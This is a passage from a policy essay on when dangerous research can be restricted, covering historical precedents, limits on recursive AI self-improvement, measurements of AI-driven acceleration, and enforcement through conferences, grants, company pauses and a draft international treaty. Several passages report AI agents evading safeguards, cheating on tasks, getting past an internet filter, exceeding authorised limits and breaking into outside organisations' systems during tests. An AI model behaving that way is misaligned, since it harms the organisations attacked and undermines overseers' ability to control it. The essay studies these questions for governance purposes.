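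| Federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research | President and White House | Since May 2025 | Too early to tell | Suspended grants, many on tuberculosis |
| Creation of mirror organisms | Scientists; White House for federal funding | Since December 2024 | Nobody can yet make one | Little so far |
| Information on nuclear weapons | Congress | Since 1946 | Mostly, apart from spies and some journalists | Less cooperation with allies and slower open research |
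| Cryptography papers | NSA and a study group, by agreement | From 1981, fading within about a decade | In part | Little |
| Export of strong encryption | State Department, later Commerce Department | Until 2000, in its strict form | Poorly | Weaker security and lost sales |
| Pregnancies from edited embryos | Scientists and many governments | Since the 1990s in some countries | One known breach, with three children | Little, because screening is available |

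### Why did some restrictions hold?

Restrictions are easier to supervise when few laboratories can do the research, because a funder can identify and contact them, more or less as NIH did in 2014. This is often used to explain why some restrictions work, and it fits cryptography, where anyone with a computer could take part and the restriction failed. But He Jiankui needed only one laboratory, and having few laboratories does not help if nobody is watching the one doing the restricted research, or if it belongs to a hostile state.

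The need for specialised materials explains the nuclear case well, since the Livermore physicists could design a bomb but lacked the materials to build it. But restrictions can work without scarce materials. Biologists stopped recombinant DNA work for seven months even though the enzymes for it were fairly easy to obtain in 1974. Scarce materials also don't guarantee that a restriction will work, since North Korea made its own plutonium despite strong opposition.

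Agreement among researchers mattered a great deal in 1974, and its absence weakened the cryptographers' arrangement. Virologists were bitterly divided about gain-of-function work in 2014, but the pause still held because one government funded most of the work. With germline editing, nearly everyone agreed to hold back, but one man went ahead. Agreement seems most useful when the harm grows with the number of people who do the research. It is least reliable when a single breach is enough to cause the harm, as it would be with a mirror bacterium.

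The 1974 letter, the 2014 pause and the rule against edited pregnancies were all narrow, so most scientists in each field could continue their work and had little reason to resist. The broader American order of 2025 interrupted tuberculosis research, and 40 organisations protested. Nuclear secrecy is the main exception, because the law is extremely broad yet has lasted eighty years. It may have survived because most physicists did not want to design bombs and those who did could work for the government.

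Restrictions are also easier to obey when researchers have a substitute for what is restricted. After Asilomar, biologists could go on cloning genes by using weakened bacteria, and embryo screening serves most couples who might want gene editing. Whether a substitute exists depends on how one describes the purpose of the research. The American reviewers who approved the two flu projects found no safer method that would answer the same questions equally well. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, argues that this test is too narrow and misses some substitutes, because quite different experiments can promote the same values. If the aim is to prevent deaths in a pandemic, research on better vaccines might serve it just as well as research on how bird flu could spread between mammals.

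These five explanations leave out money, which seems at least as important. The restrictions that held best were on research whose results few customers were waiting for. Nobody stood to earn much soon from mirror bacteria or edited babies. Recombinant DNA had little commercial value in 1974, and by the time it had a great deal, NIH was already relaxing the guidelines. Banks and software companies, however, needed strong encryption, and their pressure helped defeat the export rules.

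This reasoning rests on a few famous cases, which may be misleading. People remember dramatic successes and scandals, but a scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves no record. Berg's decision in 1971 is known mainly because of what followed. Secret breaches are also missing from the record. Someone assessing the ban on biological weapons research in 1985 might have counted it a success because breaches of it were still secret. So few cases, with so many possible explanations, can at most cast doubt on claims that any one condition is necessary or sufficient.

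### Which conditions does frontier AI meet?

Frontier AI meets two of the conditions fairly well. Few companies can train the most capable systems, and they all depend on scarce chips. Chips are a bottleneck like weapons-grade uranium, although they have far more harmless uses. This bottleneck will also weaken as better algorithms let smaller groups reach the same capability with less computation.

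Researchers disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is and about what to stop. In this respect, the field is closer to virology in 2014 than to genetics in 1974. A pause in public funding worked on virologists because they depended on grants, but it would barely affect AI companies.

A narrow rule is difficult to write because the same training run can both serve as an experiment and produce a product. Specialised systems could replace general ones for some purposes, but they would not meet the needs of a company that sells a general assistant to millions of people.

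Commercial pressure to pursue AI research is far greater than it was in any of these cases, including cryptography. The cryptographers' experience suggests that a government would struggle to keep new AI methods secret, since a leaked paper or a researcher who changes jobs can spread them. Controlling chips looks more promising, as controlling uranium did, provided inspectors can tell what the chips are being used for.

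## Should research on AI that improves itself be limited?

In 2026, scientists, campaigners and the head of a leading AI company all proposed limits on using AI systems to develop more capable ones. The restrictions on biologists mostly concerned a specific act, such as starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Recursive self-improvement is harder to define because it comes in degrees. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to improving models, and others only for a process that AI carries out entirely by itself.

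### Three places to draw the line

A limit could apply to any of three kinds of work, and each choice would forbid something different.

| Kind of work | Situation in late 2026 | What a ban would stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes code for the people who build AI | Routine; Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopts | Most programming at AI companies, including repairs to their security |
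| AI runs experiments under human direction | Growing quickly at Anthropic and OpenAI | Automated trials of new training methods, and automated safety studies |
| AI builds its successor unaided | Not yet happening, according to both companies | Nothing that anyone admits to doing |

Nobody quoted in this section wants to ban AI from writing code. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that for years researchers have used one generation of models to write code for the next. If a government forbade this, engineers at AI companies would lose a tool that every other software firm could still use.

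A limit on AI that runs experiments would affect research much more. A model can try a hundred variations on a training method while its supervisors sleep, which is how automation might speed up the field. But people still choose the question and can reject the answer, so those who want a ban at this point have to explain why supervision isn't enough.

The case for a ban is clearest when AI builds its successor unaided, because perhaps no person would then understand the new system well enough to notice a fault. Such a ban would cost companies nothing today but, like the agreement not to create mirror bacteria, would become expensive to obey when it began to matter.

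The line between directed and unaided research is also unclear. An engineer who approves every experiment a model proposes probably reads the proposals if there are five a day, but if there are five hundred, her approval is a formality, even though the software and the written procedure are the same. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, addresses this problem by asking which arrangements of people and systems need stronger safeguards. Such a safeguard might allow a model to propose changes to a training run but not to start the run.

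### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic publishes the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Michael Sellitto, who runs its policy work in Asia and the Pacific, said in December that this share had risen from about zero at the start of the year to 3% in March and 26% in August, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). He thought that without intervention, models might train the next generation with no human oversight as early as 2027.

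Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if it can complete most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. The figure therefore measures how many tasks Anthropic has handed over, not how much they matter. A company could automate nine-tenths of its tasks and still depend on a few people for the ideas that determine whether a model succeeds. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Engineers presumably hand over the easiest work first, so the rise from 3% to 26% is a poor guide to the remaining 74%.

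In September, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Nobody can convert this milestone into a percentage comparable to Anthropic's. A legislature that wanted to limit AI-led research to 25% would first have to define how OpenAI should measure its share.

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and whose staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved on this index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in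 computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

METR had several doubts about its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that staff who answered informal polls thought the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but that METR treated this as very weak evidence. One person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

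The choice of data matters too. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Suppose a law applied to any company whose progress AI had made at least 1.5 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the increase in both cases, its effect would be

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72 on the higher estimate, and

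1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.32 on the lower one.

Anthropic would be over the limit by one calculation and under it by the other, and its lawyers would know which to use.

This difficulty has already arisen in practice. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for automated research, and people who have studied the company's data disagree about whether it has crossed them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In its share sale documents, Anthropic told investors only that it might cross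 that threshold "imminently".

Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defended the decision in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, which is the problem with letting researchers decide what to keep secret, as Bacon's fellows did. A regulator would need access to the evidence withheld from the public.

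A vague threshold does less damage if crossing it triggers preparation instead of a ban. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) treats the arrival of strong autonomous research ability as a deadline for having safety, security and governance measures ready. A company that prepared six months too early would waste some money, but one that stopped its research six months too early could lose its place in the market, so it would contest every measurement.

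### Who asked for what?

According to BOL News, Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to ban fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. He argues that AI systems should not develop more capable successors without meaningful human oversight. In a post on 11 September, he discussed AI agents that had tried to evade safeguards, cheated on their tasks and coordinated actions nobody had asked for. His proposal would still allow AI to assist researchers, so it would depend on distinguishing work that humans direct from work that AI does alone, and that distinction is unclear.

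During the UN General Assembly, AI Safety Connect, the French centre CeSIA and The Future Society asked for a broader limit. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), dated 24 September, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". It objects that companies set, measure and judge their own limits, and asks governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that an independent party could verify. It also calls for an authority with power over systems that companies use only internally, auditors who choose their own tests and publish the results, and arrangements for shutting systems down in a crisis. By 28 September, 22 organisations had signed it.

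The statement leaves governments to choose the number for the threshold. This is sensible for a coalition, but the dispute over Anthropic's thresholds suggests that governments would find this choice the hardest part.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had already called for international red lines and for independent checks in place of companies' own reports, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute took up his request on 28 September. Mark Brakel, its policy director, argued in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) that governments should press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until researchers knew how to make it safe. He also wanted public investment in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China.

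By November the institute was attacking Anthropic by name. The day before the company's shares began trading, Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement whose signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, said that Anthropic should stop pursuing self-improvement and push for a law that would bind its competitors too. The institute is a campaign group and chose quotations that suited its case, but it identified a real tension between Anthropic's public warnings about self-improvement and its description of self-improvement to investors as a source of advantage.

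Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made his own proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He linked his idea of pacing to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies. By pacing he meant continuing research while giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He proposed placing evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

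Amodei (2026) became more specific on 30 November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law with five elements. One was a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company that had trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop a better one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version. The company said it might lengthen the period later.

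Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, replied that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their bill would cover even a system that a company built entirely by hand, which Bengio's proposal would not, because his targets a way of reaching superintelligence rather than superintelligence itself.

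### What the heads of government signed

Campaigners sometimes present the leaders who spoke out in September as allies, but those leaders asked for something different. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they wrote that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They then made three requests:

- Companies should adopt open safety protocols, with compulsory testing before release and access for independent evaluators.
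- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, help with verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross certain thresholds of capability.

The leaders mentioned warnings that AI development could outpace efforts to manage its risks, but they neither mentioned self-improvement nor asked anyone to slow down. The thresholds in their last request would trigger a meeting, not a halt. They also worried that countries' access to AI's benefits would become more unequal, which a strict limit might cause.

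The Finnish president's office published the call on 21 September with 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. Three signed as foreign ministers. Nobody signed for the United States or China, where companies build most frontier AI, or for Britain or France. The call remained open, and three days later AI Safety Connect counted more than 27 heads of state and government among the signatories.

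A meeting in Paris on 9 November produced a similar declaration, this time with some of the largest AI companies taking part. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that the participants pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Neither promise limits how fast a company can automate its research.

Testing was probably easier to agree on because, like the shared second choice in the voting example, it serves people with different aims.

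### What a waiting period would do

Amodei compares his waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to stop a nuclear reaction from speeding up. The comparison works best if each generation of AI takes less time to build than the one before. Suppose the first new model takes 120 days, and each later one takes half as long as its predecessor. Ten generations would take

120 + 60 + 30 + 15 + … ≈ 240 days.

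The total would never exceed 240 days, however many more generations followed. If everyone stopped work for 60 days after each model, ten generations would include nine pauses, and the total would rise to 240 + 9 × 60 = 780 days. A fixed wait slows the process most, in relative terms, when it is running fastest. Sixty days adds only half to the time needed for the first model, but it is far longer than the day or less in which the last two would otherwise arrive.

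But during the wait, companies would continue working with the best model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated the effect with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

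In September, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A straight line through the two results suggests that a 90-day wait would gain about six months, and that gaining a full year would take a wait of about six months after every model. These figures depend on a forecast that may be badly wrong. Still, Gould and Bostock identify a weakness that doesn't depend on the exact numbers, which is that a rule about the newest model leaves the second newest unrestricted.

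In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a different restriction (quoted in Willison, 2026). The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. A rival with access to that model could use it to build a better one and take the lead, so the frontier could still advance, although Howard says it would stand still by definition. His rule would spread power more evenly than Amodei's. That seems to be his main concern, since he opposes any slowing of self-improvement.

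### Cures that would arrive later

Limiting research on self-improving AI could delay the help AI might bring to the sick and the poor. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, even a few months' delay would mean the deaths of people who could have been saved.

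A rough calculation gives an idea of the stakes. Suppose more capable AI would save a million lives a year. A delay of 126 days would then cost about 345,000 lives. If the alternative is a disaster that kills all 8 billion people, the delay saves more lives than it costs, on average, provided it lowers the chance of disaster by more than

345,000 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.004%,

or about 1 in 23,000. A ten-year ban would cost 10 million lives and would have to lower the chance by at least 1 in 800.

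People who take the danger seriously will find both conditions easy to meet. But the calculation assumes that somebody uses the time to make AI safer, since otherwise the delay would only postpone the disaster. Amodei makes this point about the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. He thinks models were then too simple for researchers to learn much from them about later dangers, and that researchers can learn far more from current models.

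Supporters of a limit can add that many of the benefits don't depend on self-improvement. Hospitals and laboratories are still adopting existing systems, and Sellitto wants the world to keep deploying them while regulators restrain frontier development. This argument is convincing for diagnosis and office work, but less so for diseases that only a much more capable system could help cure.

### Safety research that needs automation

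If AI speeds up capability research while people do safety research by hand, safety research will fall further behind. A ban on AI that runs experiments could therefore stop the work most likely to keep later AI systems under control. Anthropic addresses this by exempting safety research from its 14-day wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The exemption for safety research is reasonable but hard to police, because such research can also make AI more capable, as preference learning did. A company could honestly describe a project as a study of why models make mistakes, then use the results to train a better model. An inspector would need to approve the project and also track how the results are used.

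Critics of automation also doubt whether the help would be reliable. Researchers study a new model because nobody yet knows whether to trust it, and a model with hidden faults might hide them in its safety research too. A waiting period could reduce this problem. While researchers studied the new model, older models that people have had longer to examine would do the work.

Slower development may also free people to work on safety. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and said that this let it move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Outsiders do not know how serious these problems were, or how many the company would have fixed without the delay. But the example suggests that at least some safety work is limited by a lack of people rather than a lack of AI.

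### Rivals who carry on

In June, Anthropic made the standard objection to a pause by a single company, saying it would change which company led but achieve much less than an agreement among several laboratories, as Dawn reports. Events that autumn gave this some support. While Anthropic held back its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that opposes Amodei's plan.

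A law could bind all American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If the wait delayed them by 126 days and Chinese developers carried on as before, they would lose a third to two-thirds of that lead. He calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

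Supporters of a limit reply that the lead is only worth having if the leader can control what it builds, because being American would not make a system that escaped control any safer. Brakel and Amodei both want negotiations with China, though Amodei would also keep export controls on chips. The objection is therefore much weaker against an agreement that others can verify than against restraint by one company or one country.

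Some critics worry more about the regulator than about rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks rules that only companies with many lawyers can follow will protect the leading companies. This is the old problem of regulatory capture, and Amodei's position makes it worse because his company would have to obey the law he is helping to draft. The same fixed waiting period for every frontier model would at least give officials less discretion than a power to judge each model's safety.

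### Is a runaway process near?

A limit may also be premature. Thickstun says that researchers have tried for years to make AI models train and improve new ones, with minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. The question is fair, since Anthropic's engineers develop Claude by using one model to help them train another, on chips that the company has to buy.

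Salvaggio also notes that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and that a company that seems close to an intelligence explosion may look like a good investment. He points out that METR's most useful evidence is secret and says that Anthropic commissioned the report. METR says it took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. A commercial motive is a good reason to want outside checks on the figures, but it does not show that they are false.

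The evidence since October has mostly gone against the sceptics. METR's own staff had not expected so much acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it said it had little confidence in this conclusion. However, it found that people still ran the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, so doubling the speed of development, though a large change, does not remove the need for people.

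The doubts weaken the case for some limits more than others. If AI will not be able to build its successor for decades, a ban on letting it do so unaided would block almost no research in the meantime. Such a ban also does fairly well on the general test for forbidding research, because the harm could be irreversible and human supervision preserves many of the benefits. But if a government limited AI that runs supervised experiments and the sceptics turned out to be right, it would have given up useful research for nothing. For that work, a waiting period and outside inspection are easier to defend than a ban.

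### The American government's position

The federal government has so far preferred to let companies restrain themselves. President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, rejected the call for a slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it. The White House has not asked Congress to limit the pace of AI development, but in September it reached a voluntary accord with leading companies, which Amodei says encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It also set up a channel with China for reporting incidents.

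One argument for voluntary rules is that they can be changed quickly. No official knows today what share of automated research is dangerous, and a limit written into law in 2026 might look wrong by 2028. The visitor in Plato's *Statesman* made much the same complaint about fixed laws for medicine. The companies also have some reason to be careful, since a serious accident would hurt them.

Amodei's conduct shows the weakness of relying on companies to limit themselves. He recommends that everyone wait at least 60 days, but has committed Anthropic to only 14. His choice is understandable, since a longer wait might let rivals that did not wait overtake the company. But it means that even a company whose chief executive believes in the limit will not fully observe it until its rivals are made to do the same.

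The politics may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that Democratic leaders want a bill on the dangers of AI, although the White House may be unreceptive. If Trump vetoed the bill, Democrats would need two-thirds of the vote in each house to override him, which would require many Republican votes.

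## How could a restriction be enforced on rival firms and states?

Anyone who wants to limit a line of research, such as self-improving AI, needs a way to enforce the limit. The mildest methods are the rules of academic conferences. The strongest proposed so far is a treaty that would let states attack a data centre as a last resort. Conference rules barely affect the companies that build frontier AI, while enforcing a treaty would require powers that governments could abuse.

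### Rules for publishing papers

Academics need publications to get jobs, so peer reviewers have some influence over what academics study. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht et al., 2018) proposed using that influence by having reviewers insist that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". ARCHES quotes this passage with approval. Hecht expected the change to encourage more research on reducing harm.

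In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to describe the possible good and bad consequences of their work for society. Reviewers could refer a paper to a team of ethics experts, but the organisers did not reject papers for a poor statement alone. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and the shortest statements read "Not applicable". About 10% of papers effectively opted out, with a rate of 25% among papers on theory and 1% among those on the social aspects of machine learning. Authors used words for "positive" somewhat more often than words for "negative". OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had by far the longest statement, at 4,337 words, and the company later sold access to the model.

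These figures measure how much authors wrote, but not whether anyone changed or dropped a project because of the rule. The data also leave out rejected papers and work that nobody submitted. Ashurst and colleagues think authors had an incentive to play down harms and little incentive to consider them deeply, although some still considered them deeply.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. In the 2024 version, reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects. Those who answer "no" should explain why, and they should point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use. Reviewers can still ask for an ethics review, but NeurIPS (2026) does not publicly label the papers they flag, and authors whose papers are accepted decide whether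 to publish the review. This protects authors from unfair suspicion but can keep outsiders from learning what reviewers object to.

Since 2025, conferences on language technology have printed the authors' completed checklist with each accepted paper, and they can reject a paper without review if the answers are misleading, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). This gives authors more reason to answer carefully.

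A conference's strongest sanction is refusing to publish a paper, which matters a lot to a doctoral student but very little to a company that keeps its methods secret. Jack Clark told Axios in 2018 that withholding results would definitely set research back, and he thought the setback was justified. But frontier AI has since advanced quickly despite the companies' secrecy.

### Conditions on grants

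Funders can impose conditions before a project begins, when researchers can still change it. *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Stanford, describes a university programme that withheld funding for AI research until applicants had described the risks to society and worked out with a panel how to reduce them. After a year, 58% of the researchers surveyed said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. This is better evidence of an effect than the NeurIPS figures, though it comes from a small number of people describing their own behaviour.

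A government could attach stricter conditions, such as secure storage of model weights or an outside review before release, to AI grants and time on public supercomputers. NIH enforced its recombinant DNA guidelines this way. This should work well for universities, but the leading AI companies can decline the grants. Governments have more influence over these companies as customers because they can also attach conditions to large contracts, but a company can decline those contracts too.

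### What companies do alone

OpenAI paused some of its work several times in 2026 after its agents got out of control. In July a large group of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

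On 20 September another agent got past an internet filter during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

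Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. By the end of August it had also halted hacking tests by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But in February it had withdrawn an earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

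These pauses were more than publicity, because shelving a product costs money. But each company decided what to stop and when to restart, and each was responding to faults in its own systems, for which customers, courts and regulators would blame it. Anthropic had once pledged to stop even while its rivals carried on, which is harder, but it gave up that promise. The events of 2026 give little reason to expect a company to stop for years to protect everyone else, though they suggest it will stop for weeks to repair something.

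### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, believes that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four MIRI staff members, is the most detailed plan for preventing one. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer).

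| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it beforehand, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of existing models, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The prohibition would start at 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, which is below the 2025 frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The coalition's technical body could exempt larger projects it considered safe, such as medical systems and self-driving cars. People could also keep using the 50 to 100 models above the threshold that already existed in mid-2025.

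To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have 120 days to place them in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make the main component in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given while the draft was in progress.

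Inspectors must also be able to tell what the chips are doing. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large updates, whereas chips running a finished model can work almost separately. Inspectors could therefore slow the connections between groups of chips, which would let the owner run old models but not train a new one efficiently. They could also repeat a sample of the declared calculations to check whether the results match. Scher describes all this as early-stage research. Secure monitoring devices inside the chips may be two to five years away, so at first people would have to inspect the buildings in person.

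### Why limit research as well as chips?

A fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as researchers find better methods, because they can then reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation needed falls *g*-fold each year, the time it takes to fall from *C*₁ to *C*₂ is

*t* = log(*C*₁ / *C*₂) / log *g*.

Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). Their proposed agreement would prohibit training this model today, but by then would allow it without approval.

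Their figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which estimated that the computation needed halves about every eight months. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold fall each year. Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). Estimates based on broader tests of ability have tended to be higher than Ho's original estimate, so the table includes a sixfold rate.

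| Fall in computation needed each year | Time until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (low end of Ho's interval) | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold (Scher and colleagues) | 4.2 years |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | 3.3 years |
| 5.3-fold (high end of Ho's interval) | 2.8 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |

The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken in the same way. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. If progress is threefold each year, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about a fifth of a chip within four years to keep the same level of control. A fifth of a chip is roughly as powerful as a good home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

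Progress may also come in jumps. By Ho's estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A similar discovery could make the thresholds obsolete with little warning.

But the average rates may exaggerate the danger from small machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the past improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run, and that small models had progressed far more slowly than people assumed. If so, a limit on large runs would by itself prevent researchers from benefiting from many new methods. There would still be a case for restricting research, but the coalition might have longer than four years before its thresholds failed.

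### What research would be banned?

Article VIII of the draft lists four kinds of restricted research:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly advance it towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed;
- methods of training that spread the work over many sites or are designed to evade the thresholds;
- better ways of making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

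The second and fourth items partly protect the inspections. If developers could train a large model on chips scattered across a country, slowing the connections between them would no longer help. A data centre with more efficient chips would also use less electricity and be easier to hide.

The coalition's research division would classify each restricted activity as either banned or controlled, which means scientists could do it under supervision. Governments would have to stop their citizens from funding, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, finding drugs or modelling the climate, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities.

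The boundary depends heavily on the words "significantly" and "dramatically", and preference learning shows how hard they would be to apply. Safety researchers helped develop the technique, but an official could reasonably have banned it because it cut the computation needed for a useful model. The draft is meant to give people decades to solve alignment, so it is a serious problem if its definition covers some of the most useful alignment research. The research division could make exceptions, but it would have to predict the effects of research before anyone had done it.

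### How inspectors would check on researchers

The draft relies on few people knowing how to build frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They reached 5,000 by adding up the 2,708 people credited in reports on six models and allowing for companies that publish no such lists. For comparison, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

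American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics, track where they work now, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Inspectors would compare the code for each monitored training run with the list of approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. Governments could offer former AI researchers other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

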